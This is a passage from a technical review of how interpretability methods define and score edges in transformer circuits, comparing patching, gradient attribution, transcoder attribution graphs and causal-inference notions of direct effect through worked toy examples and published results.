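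They derived these terms to train Jacobian SAEs, whose training penalizes strong links between the two sets of features. The penalty uses the sum of the terms, so a pair of features with a skip term of +0.5 and an MLP term of −0.5 would incur no penalty, although two routes with opposite effects connect them.

The SCALAR benchmark itself scores edges differently. It measures how many links between two SAEs a model needs. Fillingham and colleagues decode the upstream features, run the part of the model between the two SAEs, encode the result with the downstream SAE, and use integrated gradients to attribute each downstream feature to each upstream one. If the SAEs lie on either side of a whole transformer layer, an edge covers the skip connection, the attention block and the MLP together. To a first approximation, it measures $1 + A + M + MA$, whereas the conference version of *Sparse Feature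 Circuits* includes only the $1$ for the same pair of features. Both scores are legitimate, because the SCALAR graph has no nodes between the two states, so every route between them is direct.

The benchmark cuts edges, unlike the faithfulness tests on sparse feature circuits. It keeps the $n$ strongest edges, recomputes each downstream feature from only the upstream features still connected to it, and measures how much the model's predictions change. It repeats this for many values of $n$ and takes the area under the curve, so a lower score means that fewer edges are enough to preserve the predictions.

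The scores depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Fillingham and colleagues also proposed staircase SAEs, in which each layer's SAE can reuse all the features of earlier layers and adds some of its own. At any given layer, 55–75% of the active features came from earlier layers. In a toy model with 216,000 parameters, staircase SAEs around whole transformer layers scored 63% better than standard ones when the score was divided by the number of possible links, but about 29% worse when it wasn't. The staircase design allows many more possible links, which inflates the divided score. The transformer was the same in both cases, so a difference in the number of strong edges between two feature graphs may reflect the SAEs rather than the model.

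*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) instead gives the skip connection its own edge. Its nodes are the residual states at each token position after attention and after the MLP. The state after attention splits a sequential layer into two steps, each with one block and one skip connection. No route within a step passes through an intermediate node, so the double-counting problem does not arise.

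They don't use derivatives with respect to the output. Each state $y$ is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, one of which comes from the skip connection, and an edge scores highly if its vector is close to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big).$$

The double bars mean the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Dividing each proximity by the sum of the proximities gives each incoming edge's share of the state. For example, if the skip connection brings (4, 0) and a block adds (0, 1), the state is (4, 1), the proximities are 4 and 1, and the shares are 80% and 20%. The method then works backwards from the final state and keeps edges whose share is above a chosen threshold.

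The score is useful for describing what a state consists of, but it can miss erasure. Suppose the skip connection brings (1, 4) and the attention block adds (−1, 0). The sum is (0, 4), the proximities are 3 and 0, and the attention block gets no share. Yet the block has removed everything in the first coordinate, and a derivative or a patch could show a large effect if a later component reads that coordinate.

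An explicit skip edge can also show when a layer does very little. Ferrando and Voita found that in most layers of Llama 2-7B, the attention and MLP blocks contributed almost nothing to the state of the first full stop in a text, and nearly all the information travelled along the skip connection. In their final attention edges, however, they merge the skip connection with whatever the heads move from a token to itself, so the two can't be told apart in the edge from a token to its own next state.

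### Edges between transcoder features

SAE features describe the activations before and after an MLP, so a derivative between them passes through the MLP's nonlinearity and is accurate only near the current input. Transcoders replace the MLP, so the signal from one feature's output to a later feature's input passes only through the residual stream and attention blocks.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used this property to draw attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. For one prompt, they run the model and freeze two things at the values they took: the attention patterns and the factors by which normalisation rescales the stream. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ then follows in three steps:

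1. The source has activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, so it adds $a_s d_s$ to the stream.
2. The skip connection carries this vector forward unchanged. Attention heads copy it to other positions, and each head multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by a frozen attention weight. Let $J$ be the sum of all these routes to the target's position and layer.
3. The target reads what arrives by taking a dot product with its encoder vector $e_t$.

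The score is therefore

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} J\, d_s .$$

If the two features are at the same position with one attention block in between, $J = 1 + \sum_h \alpha_h W_h$, where $\alpha_h$ is head $h$'s attention weight on that position and $W_h$ is the head's combined value and output matrix. Suppose the source's activation is 2, the dot product along the skip connection is 0.5, and the dot product through one head, before multiplying by its attention weight of 0.5, is 0.4. The edge's score is then 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4.

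An edge in these graphs combines a part that travels directly through the residual stream with a part carried by attention heads. Heads are not nodes in these graphs, although they are in the IOI work. An edge can pass through any number of heads in a row, but it can pass through an MLP only if the transcoder writes to several layers.

Attribution graphs also don't need a second prompt, because the score uses the source's whole activation rather than the difference $u' - u$ used in the formulas of Marks and colleagues. A feature that detects a list of names might be equally active on both prompts of an IOI pair. Its outgoing edges would then all score zero in a comparison of the two prompts, but they could still be large in an attribution graph.

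### What the linear sum guarantees

With everything frozen, the input to a target feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Some of these edges come from the token embeddings and others from error nodes, which supply the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder does not reproduce. With the error terms included, the replacement model exactly matches the original model's activations and output on the chosen prompt.

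The sum is exact for the target's input, but the features Ameisen and colleagues use pass on their input only when it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise output zero. If a target has incoming edges of 1.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 1.5, its activation is 1.8. Removing the smaller edge lowers the input to 1.4, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 1.8 to zero. An edge's contribution can therefore be far smaller than the effect of removing it.

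The guarantee also covers only the original prompt. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so they stay constant in the replacement model when an experimenter changes something upstream, while the outputs of the real MLPs change too. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. A broader test supported the graphs more strongly. It compared how much each feature influences another through all paths in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. An attribution graph therefore describes the replacement model exactly and predicts the original model's behaviour fairly well.

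Attribution graphs also normally omit features that are inactive on the prompt, including those that other features have suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which features for familiar names switch off features for declining to answer. This suppression helps to explain why the model answers, but the graph leaves out the suppressed features.

### Why attention looks where it does

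Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they include a feature's effect on what information a head moves but not its effect on where the head attends. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with another "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. A head attended to the earlier "Sally" because that word also followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this.

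The same gap appeared for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that marked 1945 as the right year. Further experiments showed that the model's choice depended on features that were active on correct answers. These features probably acted by steering attention.

IOI would cause the same difficulty, because the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. With frozen attention, no edge can represent that step, however accurate the transcoders are. The feature circuits of Marks and colleagues can include it, because their derivatives run through the attention block without holding its patterns fixed. So the lack of such an edge in an attribution graph is not evidence against a mechanism that works through queries or keys.

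Perturbation experiments can also miss influences that act by changing attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model, but they kept the attention patterns fixed there too, so their tests can confirm the edges in a graph but can't detect these influences.

The missing influence has a form that researchers can decompose. Before the model converts attention scores into weights, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual states. If each state is a sum of features with activations $a$ and decoder vectors $d$, then

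$$\text{score} = \sum_{p,\,q} a_p\, a_q\; d_p^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, d_q ,$$

where $p$ runs over features at the position that is looking, $q$ runs over features at the position it looks at, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. This treats normalisation as fixed and leaves out biases. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. In the "Aunt Sally" case, a feature for the current word "Aunt" could pair with a feature on "Sally" for having followed "Aunt".

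Ameisen and colleagues proposed this approach as future work. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues carried it out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and also recorded which heads carry each edge between features. Their query-key attributions restore much of what frozen attention leaves out, but they involve many terms. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of positions. The attention weights also depend on the scores at all other positions, so a high score for one position doesn't by itself explain why the head attends to it.

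A query-key attribution also differs from a usual edge because it belongs to a pair of features that jointly affect a head. Each feature's contribution depends on the other, and if either activation falls to zero, the whole term disappears. A graph made only of links from one sender to one receiver cannot represent such a term.

### Decoders that write to many layers

The edge formula above is for a per-layer transcoder, whose features each write to one layer. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used the cross-layer version. There, each feature has a separate decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$ it writes to, and an edge adds up everything written before the target reads:

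$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell},$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and target read the stream, and $J_\ell$ carries the signal from layer $\ell$ to the target.

A cross-layer transcoder changes which effects count as direct. Suppose a feature $p$ writes 1 to the stream, a feature $q$ in the next MLP reads it and writes 2, and a later feature $t$ reads the sum. A per-layer graph has an edge of 1 from $p$ to $t$, an edge of 2 from $q$ to $t$, and an edge from $p$ to $q$. In a cross-layer transcoder, $p$ can write the 2 itself at the layer where $q$ wrote it. The graph then has a single edge of 3 from $p$ to $t$ and doesn't include $q$. In both graphs, the edges into $t$ sum exactly to its input of 3, so a researcher can't use exactness to determine which graph shows the steps that the model takes.

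In the original network, the second MLP still responds to the first one's output. The cross-layer edge includes that response, much as an edge between two heads in the IOI work includes the response of the MLPs between them. But the IOI procedure runs the real MLPs after each change, while a cross-layer transcoder learns from data which later outputs to predict from an early feature.

Ameisen and colleagues saw this shortening with a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders replaced them all with features in layer 1. Shortening paths this way makes graphs easier to read and avoids long chains that break when the transcoder misses one feature.

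In the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The shorter cross-layer graph lost this interaction. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph gives the wrong mechanism even though its edges add up correctly. An experimenter can test for this by changing the residual stream partway through the chain. If the later layers depend on the intermediate steps, the change should alter their outputs, whereas the cross-layer graph implies that the early features have already fixed those outputs.

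## When the definitions agree and when they must differ

The edge conventions can give different scores even in a network with only three values. A sender outputs $u$, which is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the second prompt. An MLP reads $u$ and outputs $m = \max(0, u - 1)$, which falls from 1 to 0 between the prompts. The receiver computes $R = u + m$, which falls from 3 to 0. The final measure is $R$ itself, so every score has the same units.

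### One edge under every convention

The edge from the sender to the receiver gets these scores:

- Edge patching gives the receiver 0 from the sender and leaves $m$ at 1. $R$ falls to 1, so the score is −2.
- Path patching, as in the IOI work, lets the MLP respond. Now $m$ falls to 0 as well, and the score is −3.
- The full derivative of $R$ with respect to $u$ on the original prompt is 1 + 1 = 2. Multiplying by the change in $u$ gives −4.
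- Jacobian subtraction removes the part of the derivative that runs through the MLP. That leaves 1, and the score is −2.
- A frozen direct path, as in an attribution graph, carries a contribution of 2. Taking it away changes $R$ by −2.

The scores −2 and −3 differ because only −3 includes the route through the MLP, so more accurate measurement would not close the gap. The scores −3 and −4 cover the same two routes, and the difference between them is an approximation error. The derivative gives −4 because it treats the MLP as responding all the way down to $u = 0$, when it stops at $u = 1$. The derivative averages 1.5 between $u = 0$ and $u = 2$, which gives the correct −3.

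### A receiver with a threshold

Now give the receiver a threshold, $R = \max(0, u + m - 2)$. It outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the second, and it needs both signals to output anything:

| Sender's direct signal | $R$ with the MLP's original signal (1) | $R$ with the MLP's second signal (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2) | 1 | 0 |
| Second (0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the direct signal from the original run lowers $R$ by 1, but restoring it in the run on the second prompt leaves $R$ unchanged. Both experiments change the same edge by the same amount and differ only in the MLP's signal. The subtracted derivative predicts a fall of 2, although $R$ can fall by at most 1, because on the original prompt the receiver is above its threshold and passes on every small change in full.

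Averaging the derivative over $u$ makes it as accurate as a patch, but the result still depends on the value chosen for $m$. The average is −1 when $m$ is held at 1, the same as removing the signal, and 0 when $m$ is held at 0, the same as restoring it. EAP-IG moves both signals together, and with many steps it would score the edge at −0.5.

A cap on the receiver reverses the pattern. If $R = \min(2, u + m)$, removing the direct signal lowers $R$ by 1, and restoring it raises $R$ by 2. The derivative on the original prompt is zero, as it was for the capped receiver that EAP missed.

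These differences disappear if the researcher measures the receiver's input instead of its output, because the input is a sum and the direct signal adds 2 to it whatever the MLP sends. Attribution graphs score edges at the receiver's input.

### Two routes that cancel

If the receiver is again the plain $R = u + m$ but the MLP now outputs $m = -u$, then $R$ is 0 on both prompts. Edge patching and subtraction still score the direct edge at −2, while path patching and the full derivative both give 0. All four results are correct for what they measure. The first two measure only the signal that the sender passes directly to the receiver, while the other two also include the MLP's output, which cancels that signal.

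Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss a block of this kind, whose output is roughly $-x$ on the prompts under study. The route through the block and the route around it each look important when tested alone, but together they make no difference. The researchers accept leaving both routes out of the explanation, provided that the claim covers only those prompts.

The joint test works only if both routes receive the same replacement prompt. Suppose the direct route gets $u = 0$ and the MLP gets $u = 1$ from a third prompt. Then $R$ becomes 0 − 1 = −1, and the routes no longer cancel. This is one reason Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a single replacement input for all the routes that a hypothesis treats as unimportant.

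| Score for the edge from sender to receiver | Plain receiver | Receiver with threshold | Cancelling MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the direct signal (edge patching) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Restoring the direct signal | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Path patching, MLP recomputed | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Full derivative | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Derivative after subtraction | −2 | −2 | −2 |

### Conditions for agreement

Suppose the network is linear, so that the receiver computes

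$$R = a\,u + \sum_i b_i w_i + c,$$

where the $w_i$ are its other inputs, some of which may depend on $u$. Changing $u$ by $\Delta$ while holding the $w_i$ constant changes $R$ by $a\Delta$, whatever values the $w_i$ have. Removing and restoring the signal therefore have effects of equal size. The total derivative is $a + \sum_i b_i\, dw_i/du$, and a correct subtraction takes away the sum and leaves $a$. Edge patching, its gradient estimate, subtraction and a frozen direct path all score the edge at $a\Delta$.

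This agreement holds only when the definitions use the same set of nodes. For example, with a linear MLP, $m = 0.5u$, the direct edge scores −2, but path patching with the MLP recomputed gives −3 because it also includes the effect through the MLP.

Agreement also requires both definitions to use the same replacement value. If $u$ were 1 on the second prompt, edge patching would score the edge at −1, while an attribution graph would still record a contribution of 2. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a way to rewrite a network that shows why. It splits an activation into its mean and a remainder, and gives each part its own node. The mean is unimportant by definition, because it can only be replaced with itself. Patching therefore scores only the remainder, whereas an attribution graph counts both parts.

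Finally, the scores must be measured at the same point in the network. Suppose a sender contributes 2 units to receiver A, which moves the logit difference by 0.1 per unit, and 1 unit to receiver B, which moves it by 3 per unit. The edge into A is stronger by 2 to 1 when measured at the receivers, but the edge into B is stronger by 3 to 0.2 when measured at the output. Edges into the same receiver would share a common factor, which would change their scores but not their ranking by size.

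Derivatives follow the linear rules even in a nonlinear network, because at a fixed input the chain rule only multiplies and adds. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) writes the derivative of a whole residual network as a sum over its routes. In *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) use separate symbols for the derivative along one edge, which holds the receiver's other inputs constant, and the full response, which includes indirect paths. If two derivative-based scores for a direct edge disagree on the same prompt, with the same nodes and units, nonlinearity can't be the cause. One of the calculations probably includes an indirect route or subtracts one twice.

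Patches and derivatives can also agree in some nonlinear networks, but each pair of scores agrees under different conditions. Removing and restoring agree if $R$ is the sum of a function of $u$ and a function of everything else. For example, both effects are 1 for $R = \max(0, u - 1) + m$, although the derivative predicts 2. The derivative agrees with removal if $R$ is linear in $u$ while the other inputs keep their original values. For the product $R = u\,m$, the derivative and removal both give −2, but restoring the signal has no effect because $m$ is 0 on the second prompt. Attention is similar because a head multiplies values by attention weights.

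### How large the difference is in real models

The gap between removing and restoring a signal has an exact form. Write $R_{11}$ for the original run, $R_{00}$ for the run on the second prompt, $R_{10}$ for a run in which only the direct signal has its original value, and $R_{01}$ for one in which only the rest does. Then

$$\underbrace{(R_{11} - R_{01})}_{\text{removing}} - \underbrace{(R_{10} - R_{00})}_{\text{restoring}} = R_{11} - R_{01} - R_{10} + R_{00}.$$

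For the receiver with a threshold this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study this quantity, which they call the interaction, for whole components and the signals that bypass them. The same algebra covers an edge if the sender's signal takes the place of the component and the receiver's other inputs take the place of the bypass. They prove that for smooth networks the interaction equals

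$$\delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the two signals between the prompts, and $\bar{H}$ is the average second derivative of everything downstream over the region between the four runs. The interaction is small when the prompts are very similar, and zero when the downstream network is linear over that region.

Their measurements fit this. They scored every head in GPT-2 small by removal and by restoration and compared the two rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when the second prompt used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on IOI with unrelated names was 0.15.

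Individual heads show the same patterns as the small receivers. Removing head 5.5, which helps to detect the repeated name, lowers the logit difference by 1.08, but restoring the head on the second prompt raises the logit difference by only 0.02. That prompt has no repeated name, so the other heads don't supply what head 5.5 needs to have an effect, just as the MLP supplies nothing to the receiver with a threshold. The name mover 9.9 is closer to the capped case, because removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.29 and restoring it raises the logit difference by 2.58. These scores are for nodes, and edge scores could differ more or less between the two directions of patching, but an edge score based on only one direction can miss the same kinds of effect.

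The effect of ablating a group of heads can change sign depending on which other heads are already ablated. Ablating all the heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated.

Different definitions of an edge can agree on some test models because of how those models are built. Tracr, for example, compiles short programs into transformer weights and stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. Two definitions that agree on these programs may still disagree on a trained language model.

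### Direct effects in causal theory

Researchers in causal inference faced the same choices before anyone drew transformer circuits. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) separates two kinds of direct effect. The controlled direct effect of a change is measured while holding the intermediate variables at values the experimenter picks, and the natural direct effect is measured while holding them at the values they would have had without the change.

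In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of treatment is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin, and the treatment does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect is nonzero if the experimenter fixes the aspirin at a sufficient dose.

The receiver with a threshold has the same structure. Restoring the direct signal while leaving the MLP as it is on the second prompt gives a natural direct effect of 0. Removing the direct signal from the original run gives the natural direct effect of the opposite change, which is −1. Fixing $m$ at 2, perhaps because that was its mean over a dataset, would give a controlled direct effect of −2. In a linear network, all three effects would be the same size.

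Pearl also shows why direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Going from the original prompt to the second, removing the direct signal alone has an effect of −1, and so does removing the MLP's signal alone, but removing both also has an effect of only −1. The total effect of a change always equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here that is −1 − 0 = −1, because restoring the MLP's signal alone has no effect. A statement such as "half of the effect is direct" therefore has no fixed meaning in a nonlinear network.

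Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because the researcher would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A language model can run on both prompts with everything else unchanged, so an edge patch computes the natural effect exactly.

Holding a variable constant can block a path that passes through it, but isolating an indirect effect requires blocking the direct link, which has no variable on it. Pearl instead changes which signal each function receives as input, and he regards such changes as more fundamental to causation than setting a variable's value. Edge patching makes this kind of change, while ordinary activation patching sets a value. Pearl extends the idea to effects along a chosen set of paths, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe their path patching as a deterministic version of this extension.

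The meaning of "natural indirect effect" varies between papers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term for the result of removing a component's original activation, but under Pearl's definition, with the second prompt as the reference, it means the result of restoring that activation.

### Direct relative to which nodes?

Both of Pearl's direct effects depend on the choice of intermediate variables. In the plain network, the sender's edge scores −2 if the MLP is a node and −3 if it isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), directness is relative to a set of variables, so a direct cause can become indirect when someone adds a variable that mediates its influence. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) makes the broader point that no set of variables is uniquely correct, although there can be good reasons to prefer one set to another.

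Adding a node to a graph can remove or create an edge between existing nodes, so deleting nodes and their edges from a fine graph doesn't always produce the correct coarse graph. If the sender influences the receiver only through the MLP, a graph without the MLP has an edge from sender to receiver, but a graph with the MLP does not. If $m = -u$, the total effect is zero, so a graph without the MLP has no edge. Adding the MLP gives a direct edge of −2 and an indirect route of +2.

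If the model and the two prompts stay the same, the sender's total effect on the receiver is the same in all of these graphs. Researchers who disagree about a direct edge can still check whether they agree about the total effect.

Some changes to the nodes leave the direct edge unchanged. Suppose the MLP's signal passes through a second MLP before it reaches the receiver, and this is the only indirect route. Holding either MLP constant blocks that route, so both choices give the same direct edge. *Equivalence between direct and indirect effects with different sets of intermediate variables* (Kuroki, 2016) gives general criteria for when two sets of variables yield the same direct and indirect effects.

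For derivatives, there is a simple rule for removing a node. If $e_{um}$, $e_{mR}$ and $e_{uR}$ are the derivatives along the three edges, dropping the MLP from the graph gives a new edge

$$e'_{uR} = e_{uR} + e_{um}\,e_{mR}.$$

In the plain network this is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, the full derivative. Patching scores have no such rule for combining them. On the greater-than task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.37, ablating MLP 2 by 0.52, and ablating both by 1.11. A researcher who merged the two MLPs into one node could not have predicted its score from their separate scores.

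### The conventions side by side

| Convention | Nodes | What an edge absorbs | What stays fixed | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge patching and ACDC | Heads and MLPs | No other component | The receiver's other inputs | Change in the output measure |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs | No other component | The receiver's other inputs, in a linear estimate | Estimated change in the output measure |
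| IOI path patching | Heads | Chains of MLPs | Other heads between sender and receiver | Change in logit difference |
| Patching of whole routes | Any; the score belongs to a set of routes | Nothing off the chosen routes | Inputs to all other routes | Change in loss or another measure |
| Sparse feature circuits (2025) | SAE features and errors, including those of residual states | At most one attention block or MLP | All intermediate nodes | Estimated change in the output measure |
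| SCALAR benchmark | SAE features at two points | Everything between the two points | Nothing between them | Contribution to a downstream feature |
| Information flow routes | Residual states | One block or skip connection | All signals, at their values on the prompt | Share of the receiving state |
| Attribution graphs, per-layer transcoders | Transcoder features, embeddings and errors | Chains of attention heads | Attention patterns and normalisation factors | Contribution to a feature's input |
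| Attribution graphs, cross-layer transcoders | As above | Attention heads and the later MLP outputs that a feature predicts | As above | As above |

Head graphs from the IOI work fold MLPs into their edges, while transcoder graphs fold attention heads into theirs, so neither kind is a coarser version of the other. The two kinds share only the token embeddings and the final output as nodes, so their edges can't be matched one to one.

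From a graph that contained both heads and MLP features, a researcher could remove the MLP features to get edges between heads, or remove the heads to get edges between features. This works if the edges are derivatives and attention patterns are treated the same way throughout. The process can't be reversed, because an edge that absorbs an MLP has one score for its direct and indirect parts combined.

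## Tests in small networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true circuit for a task in a trained language model, so comparing two graphs can show that they differ but not which one is right. In a small network with a known design, researchers can check every edge. In one such experiment, two graphs of one compiled transformer were both correct but differed because their ablation rules tested for different things. In two other networks, transcoders gave the right outputs through edges that the original networks don't have.

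### Two answer keys for one compiled model

ACDC did poorly under resample ablation on the two Tracr models that Conmy and colleagues used. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the ground-truth circuits used to score ACDC's results.

One of the two programs, X-Proportion, reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, but it uses only the embeddings, the first MLP, the second-layer head and the output.

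The two answer keys differ on the edge from the embeddings to the second-layer head, which belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. An embedding is the sum $t + q$, where $t$ represents the letter and $q$ its position, and the head uses only $q$ from this edge. Resampling replaces $t + q$ with $t' + q$, because the fourth position has the same $q$ in every prompt. This leaves $q$ unchanged, so the edge scores zero. A gradient estimate such as EAP also gives zero, since it multiplies the gradient by the same difference, $t' - t$. Zero ablation removes $q$ as well, so the head loses information that it uses.

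The answer keys of Conmy and colleagues contained the edges that matter under zero ablation: 10 for X-Proportion and 15 for the other program, Reverse, which reverses a list. Their main searches used resampling. Besides ACDC, they tried Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask that ablates as many components as possible while preserving the output, and HISP, which estimates each component's importance from a gradient. They scored each search by the area under a curve that tracks how many right and wrong edges it keeps as the threshold changes. A score of 1 means perfect separation:

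| Search method | X-Proportion, resampling | X-Proportion, zeros | Reverse, resampling | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5. Conmy and colleagues joined the measured points of each curve pessimistically, so a method can score below 0.5 without ranking the edges backwards.

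Subnetwork Probing did not recover the edges perfectly even with zero ablation, for a different reason. It identified exactly the right nodes in both models, but it scores only nodes. Conmy and colleagues built a graph from its results by including every edge between two selected nodes, and some of those edges carry nothing that the program uses.

Miller and colleagues kept resampling, adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges, and changed the edges counted as correct to those that matter under resampling. ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP then all recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC already worked on edges, so its improvement came from changing which edges counted as correct.

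As with IOI, the choice of ablation helps to define the task. The zero-ablation key is right if the task includes working out positions, and the resampling key is right if positions are given. Conmy and colleagues describe a third option in an appendix, randomising the positional embeddings in the second prompt. Positions then differ between the two runs, so edges that carry them can affect the output. Without this change, ACDC under resampling found none of the components that depend only on position.

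Tracr's tidy layout makes perfect recovery easier than in a trained model, but it doesn't cause the ambiguity about the task. Miller and colleagues also found that scores for circuits in trained models depend on which ablation is used.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Both answer keys describe edges in the compiled model, and anyone can confirm those edges by running the model. A graph of transcoder features describes a second network, trained to imitate the compiled model. This second network can match the compiled model's outputs exactly and still compute them differently.

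Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false, and determines whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

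where $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Neuron $e$ outputs 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and 0 otherwise, and the other three work the same way. The second layer has one neuron, which gives the answer:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough pressure towards sparsity, it never activated a second-layer feature but still reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. Eight first-layer features produced these outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and each writes the intermediate values and the answer together. Each of the other four detects that one of the two conditions has failed and cancels the corresponding values. A per-layer transcoder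 was just as accurate, but its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

Edge patching and derivatives agree about the original network, and the cross-layer graph contradicts both, so the difference isn't another case of edge conventions disagreeing about what counts as direct. On the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, the values of $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Replacing $e$ with 0 on the edge to the last neuron lowers $i$ by 1, and the derivative predicts the same fall. Both methods give the direct edge from $a$ to that neuron a score of zero.

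The transcoder's features respond to combinations of all four inputs, while each first-layer neuron in the original network takes input from only two. The cross-layer graph therefore does not simply fold the second MLP into its edges, the way a graph of heads can. Folding it in would leave $e$ and $g$ as the senders.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

For the same input, a transcoder that follows the network's own steps needs three active features, one each for $e$, $g$ and $i$, but a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that detects the whole input and writes all three values.

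How much this saves depends on how training enforces sparsity:

- Some methods limit only the number of active features. The count falls from three to one, and the extra decoder vectors are free.
- Anthropic's method also penalises the length of a feature's decoder vectors, but it first joins them into one long vector. If each of the three values has size 1, the single feature's joined vector has length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$, while three separate features have a total length of 3.

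In general, the penalty for a feature that writes to $N$ layers with equal strength is about $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty for a feature that writes to one. Nine separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of 9 units, while one feature that writes to all nine layers would have a penalty of 3.

A lookup table needs more features than a step-by-step computation, but the penalty doesn't prevent this shortcut because it applies only to features that are active on a given input. This transcoder had 32 features per layer and only 16 inputs, so it had room for a separate feature for every input. No dictionary could list every possible text, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder for a language model may have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

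They suggest penalising each decoder vector's length separately, so that writing to nine layers would incur a penalty of 9, but they hadn't tested this. One reader who tried it on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but still allow short ones.

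A large cross-layer transcoder shows a pattern that fits the incentive. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, with the distribution of 360 active features among the layers learned during training. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its reconstruction difficulty would suggest, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features that can write to later layers with little extra overhead. The counts alone can't show whether those features skip real steps or continue a signal that later layers only strengthen.

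### Does matching behaviour make a circuit faithful?

In an online discussion of the Boolean experiment, readers asked whether a circuit that gives the right outputs can be unfaithful in a way that matters. One reader cared only about unfaithfulness that leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This reader wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder fails, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. For example, with $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network has $e = 3$ and outputs 2, even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. Training did not determine the transcoder's output on such an input.

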